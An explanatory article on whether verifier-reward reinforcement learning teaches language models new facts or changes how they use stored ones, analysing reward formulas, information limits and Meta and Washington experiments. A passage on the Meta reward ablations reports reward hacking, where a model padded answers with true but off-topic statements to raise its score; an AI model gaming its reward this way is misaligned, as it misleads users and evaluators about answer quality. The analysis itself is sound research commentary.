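# Does reinforcement learning with claim verifiers add knowledge to a language model, or change how it uses what it knows?

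## How verifier-reward training works, and what adding knowledge would look like

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the process it stores a lot of facts, many of which it can repeat without looking them up. It also makes fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Since 2023, several groups have tried to reduce hallucinations through further training. An automatic system checks the factual statements in the model's answers against documents, and training makes the answers that pass more probable. Newer versions use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn high numerical rewards.

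Models make fewer false statements after verifier-reward training, but it is less clear why. A model might have learned new facts, it might recall facts it had already stored more reliably, or it might leave out claims it is unsure of. The reason determines how far the method can go. Training that only improves recall or filters out uncertain claims is limited by a knowledge ceiling, which is the most a model can be trained to state correctly without being given facts it had not stored.

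### One training step

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues from Meta's research group (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. The starting model is the model before factuality training. It may come straight from pretraining on text or, like this one, may already have had instruction training. The researchers first taught the model to reason before answering, using a short round of supervised training on answers that had done well when checked, and then began the reinforcement learning.

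A training step starts with a prompt, such as a request to describe a chemist's career. The current model writes four answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

The answers then go to a claim verifier, an automatic system that checks whether evidence supports each claim in an answer. A larger language model first breaks every answer into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), whose scoring method much of this work builds on, defines a claim as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, because a single sentence in an answer can mix true and false information. For example, "She was born in Lyon in 1921 and taught at Geneva" contains three claims: the birthplace, the year and the post. The system runs a web search for each claim, and the larger model reads the results and judges whether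 they support it. "Supported" means supported by the source consulted, a relative standard that Min and colleagues chose deliberately, so a true claim that the source never mentions can count against the model being trained.

Training then combines the dozens of verdicts on an answer's claims into a single reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a reward that rises with the share of supported claims and includes a bonus when another model prefers the answer to one from the starting model. Other groups use other formulas.

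The update itself follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer with its siblings. If an answer i in a group of N has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their average is 0.45, so their advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The original method also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, but the Meta version does not. The update raises the probability of the last two answers and lowers that of the first two. If all four had earned the same reward, their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with others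 for the same prompt, which is why the method usually needs many samples.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an update makes true claims less likely when they appear in a poor answer and false claims more likely when they appear in a good one. The training signal can separate true claims from false ones only over many prompts and rollouts. GRPO also limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, to keep single steps small.

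A last term, the KL penalty, keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The full objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes drift more strongly. Without the penalty, a model could get high rewards while losing much of what it did well before.

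In this loop, the search returns documents to the verifier but not to the model being trained. The update changes only the probabilities of answers that the model itself wrote.

This arrangement is recent. Earlier work trained offline, on answers collected once. In online reinforcement learning, the current model writes new answers, and their scores are used to update it before it writes more. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, scored their claims against Wikipedia or by the model's own consistency, and used the scores to form pairs of a preferred and a less preferred answer. It then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of such pairs without sampling new answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from single tasks such as biographies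 to general instructions, and built factuality pairs only for prompts that call for facts. Slow checking held back online training. VeriScore, a standard pipeline for checking claims, took about two minutes per answer. The Meta group, whose paper first appeared in 2025, ran the checks in parallel and needed less than five seconds. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) dropped claim extraction; its verifier compares the whole answer with web pages gathered in advance and looks for contradictions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) moved the searching to before the reinforcement learning. It sampled the starting model eight times per prompt, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and scored later answers against a checklist of the confirmed claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats the Meta reward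 and the contradiction check as the two representative online baselines.

### What the measurements measure

Most studies of long answers report precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. Precision ignores how much an answer contains, so a model could raise its score by declining to answer or by stating fewer facts, as Min and colleagues warned from the start. Many papers therefore also report the number of supported claims in an answer, called the correct-claim count or sometimes "detail level".

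This literature uses "recall" for two unrelated things. In work on long answers, it usually means coverage, or how many of the relevant facts an answer contains. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for an open question, so papers use Recall@K, the number of supported claims divided by a fixed number K. With K = 32, an answer with 20 supported claims scores 0.625. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object that K is close to arbitrary and that a long answer can score above 1, so they report the number of supported claims instead. In work on short questions, "recall" means producing a fact from the model's own parameters, without looking anything up. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) study this kind of recall in *Beyond Reasoning*. A model that knows a subject well but writes only two lines about it can have excellent factual recall and poor coverage. Here, "coverage" refers to the first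 meaning and "factual recall" to the second.

A language model's knowledge can be stored, accessible, or stated. Stored knowledge is the facts encoded in its parameters, accessible knowledge is what it produces with reasonable probability when asked, and stated knowledge is what it puts in its answer. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish "parametric" from "expressed" knowledge, and say their method aims to have the model express what it has already learned rather than learn new facts. Researchers can't observe stored knowledge directly, so they infer it from what a model can be made to say.

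Short questions allow sharper tests than long answers do. Chen, Asai and colleagues asked their models questions twice, once telling them to abstain (say "I don't know") when uncertain and once requiring a best guess (a forced-answer test). If wrong answers become rarer when the model may abstain but forced-answer accuracy doesn't change, the model has become more selective about what it says.

The other tool is repeated sampling. A model's greedy answer takes the most probable next token at every step, so it can miss facts that the model would give in other samples. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct; Yang and colleagues take k up to 256. If a single sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a fact that the model gives once in a hundred tries, pass@1 is 1 per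 cent but pass@256 is about 92 per cent. Training that raises the rate to two in three changes the greedy answer but raises pass@256 only to nearly 100 per cent. If the model instead learned a fact it had lacked, both the greedy answer and pass@256 would improve.

### Three explanations and their expected signs

Suppose first that training only makes a model leave out claims it is unsure of. Its answers then contain fewer claims. The number of correct claims stays the same if the model drops only false claims, and falls if it also drops some true ones. Forced-answer accuracy and pass@k, at any k, should stay the same because the model's best guesses have not changed.

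If training instead improved access to stored facts, correct claims would replace false ones. The answer could stay the same length, and the number of correct claims would rise. Forced-answer accuracy would also rise, because the right answer would more often be the most probable one. Pass@k at large k should stay roughly the same, because enough samples from the starting model would already have included those facts.

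If the model has learned new facts, all of these gains appear, and pass@k also rises at large k. Only this last change distinguishes learning new facts from better access to facts the model already had.

| Explanation | Total claims | Correct-claim count | Forced-answer accuracy | Pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits doubtful claims | falls | level, or falls | level | level |
| Reaches stored facts more reliably | roughly level | rises | rises | roughly level |
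| Learns facts it lacked | level or rises | rises | rises | rises |

An invented example shows why the columns are necessary. A model writes an answer with 30 claims, 9 of them correct, for a precision of 30 per cent. The model is then asked a short question about each claim, and its best guess is right for the same 9. When it answers each question 256 times, it gives the right answer at least once for 18 questions, the original 9 plus another 9 whose answers it stores but seldom produces. It never gives the right answer to the other 12.

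Training could change the model in any of the three ways. The model could drop 15 false claims and keep everything else. It could replace 9 false claims with the 9 facts it stored but seldom produced. Or it could learn 9 of the 12 missing facts and state those instead.

| | Claims | Correct | Precision | Forced-answer accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 9 | 30% | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
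| Omits 15 false claims | 15 | 9 | 60% | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Reaches 9 stored facts | 30 | 18 | 60% | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Learns 9 missing facts | 30 | 18 | 60% | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Precision doubles to 60 per cent in all three cases, so a paper that reported only precision could not distinguish between omission, better access to existing knowledge, and learning. The number of correct claims shows whether omission explains the gain, but neither that count nor forced-answer accuracy can separate access from learning. Only repeated sampling can, so studies of long answers alone cannot settle whether training added knowledge, however carefully they count claims.

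Pass@k can make a stored fact look newly learned, or a newly learned fact look as if it was already stored. If a model produces a stored fact once in ten thousand tries, its pass@256 is only about 2.5 per cent, so the fact would look new if training made it the model's usual answer. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a fact's failure to appear in 128 samples as a sign that it is hard to reach, and draw no conclusion about whether the model stores it. Conversely, if a question has fifty plausible answers and the model guesses among them at random, 256 tries will almost certainly include the right one, so a fact it learns later will seem to have been there all along. Facts learned during training show only in questions about those facts, so a gain in forced-answer accuracy on questions whose facts never came up in training points to better access.

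Real training can also mix the three changes. If an answer goes from 30 claims with 9 correct to 20 claims with 12 correct, the final precision is again 60 per cent. This pattern matches no single row of the first table, because the total number of claims falls, as under omission, while the number of correct claims rises.

The number of correct claims can also rise without any of the three. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

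## What a verifier's verdict can teach a model, in theory

The facts about immigration law in the reply on Leon Wildes came from the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning could make replies like it more common, but it could not supply the missing details of his career, because the verifier passes very little information to the model. Suppose a model writes that a chemist was born in 1921, when the correct year is 1923. The verifier finds the correct year in its search results and marks the claim as unsupported, but the model receives only a lower score for the whole answer. The update makes "1921" less probable, and most of the freed probability goes to years that were already likely, whether or not 1923 is one of them. Supervised training on a sentence containing "1923" would raise the probability of that year directly.

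How much reinforcement learning with a claim verifier can achieve depends on which claims the reward encourages a model to state, and on whether the model can guess a fact it never stored.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Suppose an answer has T claims, F of them supported, and the model could add one more claim that is correct with probability p. If the reward is plain precision, F/T, the extra claim changes it on average to (F + p)/(T + 1). Adding the claim therefore raises the expected reward only if p > F/T, meaning the claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer. Dropping a doubtful claim raises the answer's precision, so each remaining claim then needs a higher probability of being right to be worth keeping. If this continues, only the facts the model is surest of remain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this shortcut in their experiments.

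Their own reward adds a term for detail:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F),

plus the bonus for beating the starting model's answer. The weight λ sets how much the number of supported claims counts. Leaving the bonus aside, an extra claim changes the first term by [p − F/(T + 1)]/(T + 2) on average and the second by about λp/(1 + F). The sum is positive when

p > [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2)/(1 + F)].

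For an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, the bar is 0.73 at λ = 0, 0.72 at λ = 0.01 and 0.64 at λ = 0.1 (0.646 without the approximation for the logarithm). The bonus can lower the bar a little further. If it were worth 0.1, and an extra claim raised the chance of earning it by one percentage point, the bar at λ = 0 would fall from 0.73 to 0.69.

Other rewards subtract a fixed penalty for each error. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave long answers 2 points for every correct fact and −3 for every incorrect one. Adding a claim with probability p of being correct then raises the expected reward if 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6, whatever else the answer contains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule for short questions. If a correct answer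 scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. An answer has 40 claims in four groups of ten, with probabilities of being correct of 0.98, 0.92, 0.7 and 0.4, so 30 are correct on average. Suppose the model can tell the groups apart and leaves out any claims that lower its expected reward.

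| Reward | Bar for an extra claim in the full answer | Claims in the best answer | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/T | 0.75 | 10 or fewer | 9.8 or fewer |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.73 | 20 | 19 |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.1·log(1 + F) | 0.64 | 20 | 19 |
| +2 per correct claim, −3 per incorrect | 0.60 | 30 | 26 |

The third reward's bar starts at 0.64 but rises to about 0.75 once the model has dropped the ten worst claims, so the model drops the claims at 0.7 too. In this example, λ would have to exceed roughly 0.22 for the answer with 30 claims to score higher than the one with 20. All four rewards raise precision, but they also make the model drop some true claims.

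The signal about any one claim is weak. Under F/(T + 1), a claim with p = 0.4 lowers the expected reward of the full answer by 0.008, while chance variation in the other claims moves the reward by about 0.057 in either direction. A model is therefore unlikely to learn that one particular claim is doubtful. It can more easily learn a habit that helps across thousands of prompts, such as leaving out exact dates for obscure people.

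The contradiction check of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. If errors are independent, adding a claim with probability p of being correct multiplies the chance of earning the reward by p, so a doubtful claim always lowers the expected score. An answer with twenty claims, each 95 per cent likely to be correct, earns the reward 36 per cent of the time, while a refusal always earns it. The loss from doubtful claims is smaller in practice, because a false claim lowers the reward only if a document contradicts it.

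The KL penalty keeps claims in the answers, and the researchers say they rely on it to retain the probability of correct answers. Suppose the starting model includes some claim in 19 answers out of 20. A model that always leaves it out diverges from the starting model by at least ln 20, or about 3. With their β of 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty is about 0.003. If the rest of the answer passes 36 per cent of the time, leaving out the claim raises the expected reward by 0.36 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.003 unless p is above about 0.99. A run that reached the optimum of this objective would therefore lose nearly every claim the model was not almost certain of. The researchers stopped well before that, ending training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 per cent on any benchmark of general ability, and the trained models stated nearly as many correct claims as before.

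### Guess and confirm

A model could still learn new facts from a verifier, because the verifier checks claims against documents that the model may never have seen. If a model that doesn't know the chemist's birth year guesses 1923, the verifier confirms it, the score goes up, and the update makes 1923 more probable. After enough repetitions, the model would state a fact it had not stored. The KL penalty would not prevent this. At β = 0.001, the penalty for turning an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 into a certainty is only 0.009, and the reward can be as high as 1.

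Learning a new fact from verdicts is difficult because of the number of guesses it can take. Suppose a model stores nothing relevant to two questions and picks at random among the plausible answers. One question asks in which of Canada's ten provinces someone was born, and the other asks for a four-digit catalogue number, with 10,000 possible values. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. Singling out one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, or about 3.3 for the province and 13.3 for the catalogue number, and a binary verdict supplies at most one.

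| | 10 possible answers | 10,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Fewest yes-or-no verdicts that could supply them | 4 | 14 |
| Average number of rollouts to the first correct guess | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one correct guess in 40 rollouts | 98.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of groups of four rollouts with no correct guess | 66% | 99.96% |

A model gets forty rollouts per prompt if training goes through its prompts ten times with four rollouts each. That is plenty for learning the province but almost no help with the catalogue number. The gap between 14 verdicts and 10,000 rollouts arises because the verdict on a guess at a single number is nearly always "no", so it carries only about 0.0015 bits. GRPO also discards most of these verdicts. In principle the model could learn from a miss that one number is wrong, but a group of four misses produces no update.

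A model could learn some facts in fewer guesses by guessing them in parts. If it wrote "the catalogue number begins with 4" as a separate claim and were rewarded for it, it could find the digits one at a time, in about 40 guesses rather than 10,000. It could find a date in a similar way, starting with the century and then the decade. But the model would have to make these partial claims on its own, and some facts, such as the name of a person's doctoral supervisor, can't be divided this way.

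Guess-and-confirm is even harder in long answers. In an answer with 40 claims, one lucky guess raises the reward by about 0.024, less than half of the usual variation from the other claims. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is also far below the thresholds of 0.6 to 0.75 derived above, so on average the reward trains the model to leave it out, usually before the right guess has turned up. Rewards that penalize errors discourage the guessing that this kind of learning depends on. Guess-and-confirm is most likely to work on short questions with plain right-or-wrong scoring, where a guess never scores less than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring also encourages hallucination.

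Verifier mistakes add to the problem. If a verifier wrongly accepts one false claim in a hundred, then among 10,000 random guesses at the catalogue number it will confirm the right answer about once and wrong answers about a hundred times. If there were only ten possible answers, it would confirm about eleven right guesses for every wrong one.

Li and colleagues' checklists are meant to approximate what the starting model reliably knows, but they can include lucky guesses. A model guessing among ten possible answers has a 57 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight samples, so some items on such a checklist may be facts the model never stored. With 10,000 possible answers, the chance is 0.08 per cent.

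### How much information a score carries

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates more generally how much information reinforcement learning provides. Every token of the target text carries information in supervised learning, whereas policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, give a single reward for an attempt thousands of tokens long. The company concludes that a model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning. At one bit per sample, the model in its own run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples each, could have absorbed 320,000 bits. The same count gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts.

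If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small set of weights should be able to hold it. The company also tested this, using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On mathematics problems, the smallest possible version, with 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, did as well as training the whole model. This supports the estimate only indirectly, because the test measured accuracy and not bits.

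*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, by the blogger bledden, tests a closer analogue to learning a fact, which is memorizing a random value between 1 and N. In theory, supervised training needs about the same number of examples whatever N is, while training with a right-or-wrong reward needs a number that grows in proportion to N. The author reports that the results of 60 training runs matched this prediction. This is one person's test on a toy problem, but the problem has the same structure as the catalogue number example.

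A factuality reward can carry more than one bit because the number of supported claims takes many values. In the invented answer with 40 claims, the number of correct ones varies enough to carry a little over 3 bits. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had about 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, so one pass with four rollouts per prompt would yield 16,000 scores and around 52,000 bits. In theory, that is enough to specify almost 4,000 facts with 10,000 possible values each, so the bit count alone does not rule out learning new facts. But the information is mostly about which of the model's frequent claims tend to fail. Very little of it concerns facts that the model almost never guesses.

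Learning one fact by guess-and-confirm would not help a model answer questions about other facts. Kalai and colleagues build this property into their definition of arbitrary facts, whose correct answers are random and independent across questions. Real facts are not fully independent, and training could teach a model which answers are common, for instance that many of the people in a dataset are politicians. The model would then guess somewhat better about people it doesn't know, so a small gain on questions whose facts never came up in training is weaker evidence of better access to existing knowledge than a large gain.

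### Training that supplies the fact

Supervised fine-tuning does give a model the missing fact, because the target text contains it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained. They used questions built from Wikidata, such as who founded a given organization. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time taking one greedy answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36 per cent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

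The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions was at its peak, it had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown. With longer training it did memorize the new facts, and its answers to other questions got worse. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

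The line explained 86 per cent of the variation. In the most extreme case, a model was trained only on unknown facts until it had memorized them all. Its accuracy on test facts that it had originally answered correctly every time was then 55.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent at the best early stopping point.

Memorizing unknown facts hardly helped the model with other unknown facts, on which no fine-tuned version scored above 3.2 per cent. But fine-tuning could improve access to facts the model already partly knew. Training on facts that its greedy answers got right only some of the time raised accuracy on test facts of the same kind to 69.9 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent after training on facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. They tested a single model on short questions, and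 leave open whether the same holds for preference training.

Kang and colleagues explain the errors differently. They argue that a fine-tuned model given an unfamiliar question falls back on whatever response did best, on average, across the unfamiliar examples in its training. They call this a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and made the correct answer B or C for every unfamiliar example. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

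They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. Two models earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. The first also lost 3 for abstaining, and as questions became less familiar it guessed more and more at random. The second lost nothing for abstaining, and it abstained instead. Neither model learned the answers to unfamiliar questions from the reward, which determined whether the model guessed or abstained.

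Results for long answers were similar. Automatic fact-checking was too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained a second model to predict its scores. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised training described a yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. After reinforcement learning, it wrote one line about short films with puppets. Across film and book plots, the share of true facts rose from 45 to 80 per cent, with at least as many true facts per answer and far fewer false ones. The model that predicted the scores could not look anything up, so little of this improvement came from guess-and-confirm.

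Later work has mostly supported the view that new facts are hard to add after pretraining. *Gradual Learning* (2024), a study of fine-tuning on facts that a model has only partly mastered, reviews the evidence and concludes that models have trouble learning and using such knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason for the damage. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 chose instruction-training examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining.

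Supervised fine-tuning on unknown facts reinforces a confident answer to every unfamiliar question, whereas guess-and-confirm training with a verifier reinforces only the few guesses that turn out right and makes the rest less likely. Because the verifier reinforces so few answers, it adds fewer facts than fine-tuning does, and it should also do less of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

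### The floor set by rare facts

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many missing facts. They prove that a model that has only had pretraining must make errors at a certain rate, even if its training data contain none. The rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the data, because that number indicates how many others never appear. Alan Turing's estimator for unseen events works the same way: if 20 per cent of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a 20 per cent chance of being something new. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate err satisfies, with probability of at least 99 per cent,

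err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the training data. If sr is 20 per cent, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million examples, the floor is about 18 per cent, less δ. With a million examples it is only about 8 per cent, less δ, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for small datasets. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

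Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, so a pretrained model cannot escape the floor. Later training can escape it by moving the model away from the training distribution, most simply by teaching it to abstain. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

The theorem divides a model's false claims into two kinds. Some concern facts that were in the training data but that the model recalls badly, and better recall could correct these. Others concern facts that the data never contained. A verifier can reduce this second kind by teaching the model to leave such claims out, or by confirming lucky guesses. A model that guesses birthdays at random would need an average of 365 rollouts for each person to get the date right once.

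## Counts of correct and false claims before and after training

Two experiments with online reinforcement learning counted the claims in long answers before and after training. False claims fell by more than half in both, but the results for correct claims seem to conflict. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, found that their model stated more correct claims after training. Chen, Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, found that theirs stated about as many as before, although its answers contained less than half as many claims in total.

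| Averages per answer | All claims | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks, before | 45.6 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% |
| After | 39.8 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% |
| Washington: Qwen3-8B on biographies, before | 30.0 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 23.8% |
| After | 13.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 54.2% |

The "false" column counts every claim that the retrieved evidence didn't support, including some true ones. Precision is lower than the ratio of the two counts because it is an average of shares that gives small and large sets of claims equal weight.

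In the Meta result, the model made fewer claims in total after training but more correct ones, which looks like a mixture of omission and better access to stored facts. The Washington result looks like omission alone.

### The Meta experiment

The Meta group first tried to pick out the factual questions from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but too many of the results were poor, so it had Llama 4, a larger Meta model, write 7,000 questions in the style of real user prompts and of an existing set of factual questions. Topics include how anti-reflective coatings work and what a DNS resolver does. The group used 3,000 questions for supervised training and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

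For the supervised stage, the researchers wrote two worked examples in which an assistant reasons about what it knows before it answers and leaves out details it is unsure of. In one, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the assistant thinks the rally began at around 7:30 pm but isn't sure, so it leaves the time out. In the other, about a French cave, it leaves out the discoverers' names for the same reason. The starting model followed these examples to write ten answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest precision became the training target.

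The training stage before GRPO raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent but cut the number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. GRPO then raised precision to 68.1 per cent and correct claims to 29.0 per answer, an increase of two-thirds. Nearly half of the total gain in precision therefore came with a loss of correct claims.

The group also trained a model offline on preference pairs like those in FactTune, a method Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023. They formed 3,700 pairs of answers using the supervised stage's recipe. In each pair, the preferred answer's precision was at least ten points higher, and the two answers differed in length by no more than about 10 per cent. Without the length limit, the model would have learned to favour short answers, because removing false statements usually shortens an answer. This model reached a precision of 67.8 per cent, almost the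 same as online training, with 25.7 correct claims. But its answers were worse in other ways. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred them to the starting model's answers only 37.8 per cent of the time. On this measure, called the win rate, 50 per cent means that the two models are equally good. The online model's win rate was 54.4 per cent.

The averages combine very different results across benchmarks. On LongFact and FAVA, two sets of general factual questions, the online model's precision rose by about 20 points but its correct-claim count barely moved (36.8 to 37.2 and 30.7 to 30.8, respectively), so the training mostly removed false claims. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked questions, the count rose from 7.8 to 20.2, about two-fifths of the total increase, but the win rate was 47.1 per cent, slightly worse than parity. On biographies, the only benchmark the two groups share,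 the count rose from 10.3 to 14.8 with a win rate of 59.8 per cent. The six starting counts average 24.1, not the published 23.5, so the overall increase may be nearer 20 per cent than the reported 23 per cent.

One published pair of answers shows all the changes. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model wrote that a British physician named John Watts had founded it in 1738, that its emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year, and that a riot in 1839 had killed 13 patients. The trained model left out the founder, the number of visits and the riot. It gave the correct founding year, 1736, and added the street address. The researchers list the founding year among the suppressed details, but the trained model corrected it. The new answer also contains a good deal of padding, such as a sentence about how the hospital has adapted to the needs of the city.

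In a lay summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say the training teaches the model to refrain from unsupported claims. That describes what happened to the claims about the founder and the riot, but not the address.

### What the reward does to the count

The Meta group repeated the reinforcement learning with different weights on the detail term (λ) and on the relevance bonus for beating the starting model's answer (μ). The main model used λ = 0, which removed the detail term, and μ = 0.1.

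| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Correct | False | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail, relevance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
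| Precision, more detail, relevance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the number of correct claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This is surprising, because the researchers warn in the same paper that such a reward teaches a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. But a model can increase the reward either by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe ones. If 30 of 40 claims are correct, adding one that is certain to be right raises the reward, F/(T + 1), from 0.732 to 0.738. General statements about a topic are an easy source of safe claims, and the win rate of 43.5 per cent suggests that the model used them.

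The small detail term made this worse. The correct-claim count rose further and precision rose to the highest value in the table, but the win rate fell to 36.9 per cent. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Judged only on precision and correct claims, this model would have been better than the one the researchers chose.

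The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50 per cent. With the bonus and a small detail term, the model wrote 45.6 claims per answer, the same number as the starting model, but 9.3 more were correct and 9.3 fewer were false. The judge still slightly preferred its answers to the starting model's. Of all the runs, this one comes closest to what better access to stored facts would produce.

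Raising λ tenfold, to 0.1, increased the number of correct claims to 44.2, 88 per cent above the starting model. Precision hardly changed, at 67.0 per cent, and the win rate fell to 45.7 per cent. Compared with the run at λ = 0.01, the model made 15.6 more claims per answer, of which 11.4, or 73 per cent, were correct, against 72 per cent of the claims it was already making. If the model had been adding more obscure facts, the added claims should have been less reliable. Since they were just as reliable and the judge preferred the answers less often, many of the added claims were probably easy or off the subject.

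### The Washington experiment

Chen, Asai and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasoned before answering, and trained it without a supervised stage. Their prompts came from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contain checkable facts, and the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each in advance. During training, a verifier with 32 billion parameters looked for contradictions between an answer and the eight passages that matched it best. The verifier's instructions included the sentence "Omitting information is not a factual error."

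Under this reward, adding a safe claim does not change the score, whereas under the Meta reward it raises the score a little. This would explain why the Washington model did not add claims. The KL penalty kept it from dropping nearly all of them. When the researchers varied the penalty's weight β, a value of 0.001 produced short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 kept the answers informative. They used 0.001 for their model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for the one with 4 billion, so they may have run this comparison on the smaller model. Either way, the number of claims left after training depends heavily on β.

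The researchers interpret the biography counts as selective filtering, in which the model dropped claims it was unsure of and kept those it knew. If it only deleted claims, it kept 8.6 of its 8.8 correct ones (98 per cent) and removed 16.2 of its 21.2 false ones (76 per cent). To do that, it would have to distinguish true claims from false ones very well. The same model was less precise on short questions, where it lost some correct answers when it learned to say "I don't know". It may well have dropped some correct claims from the biographies too, and replaced them with correct claims it had not stated before. Something similar happened in one answer the researchers print, about American states named after royalty. The trained model left out false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added correct examples that the starting model had not given.

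Dropping claims did not make the answers seem worse to a judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the trained model wrote shorter answers, and the judge preferred them to a reference model's answers 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent before training.

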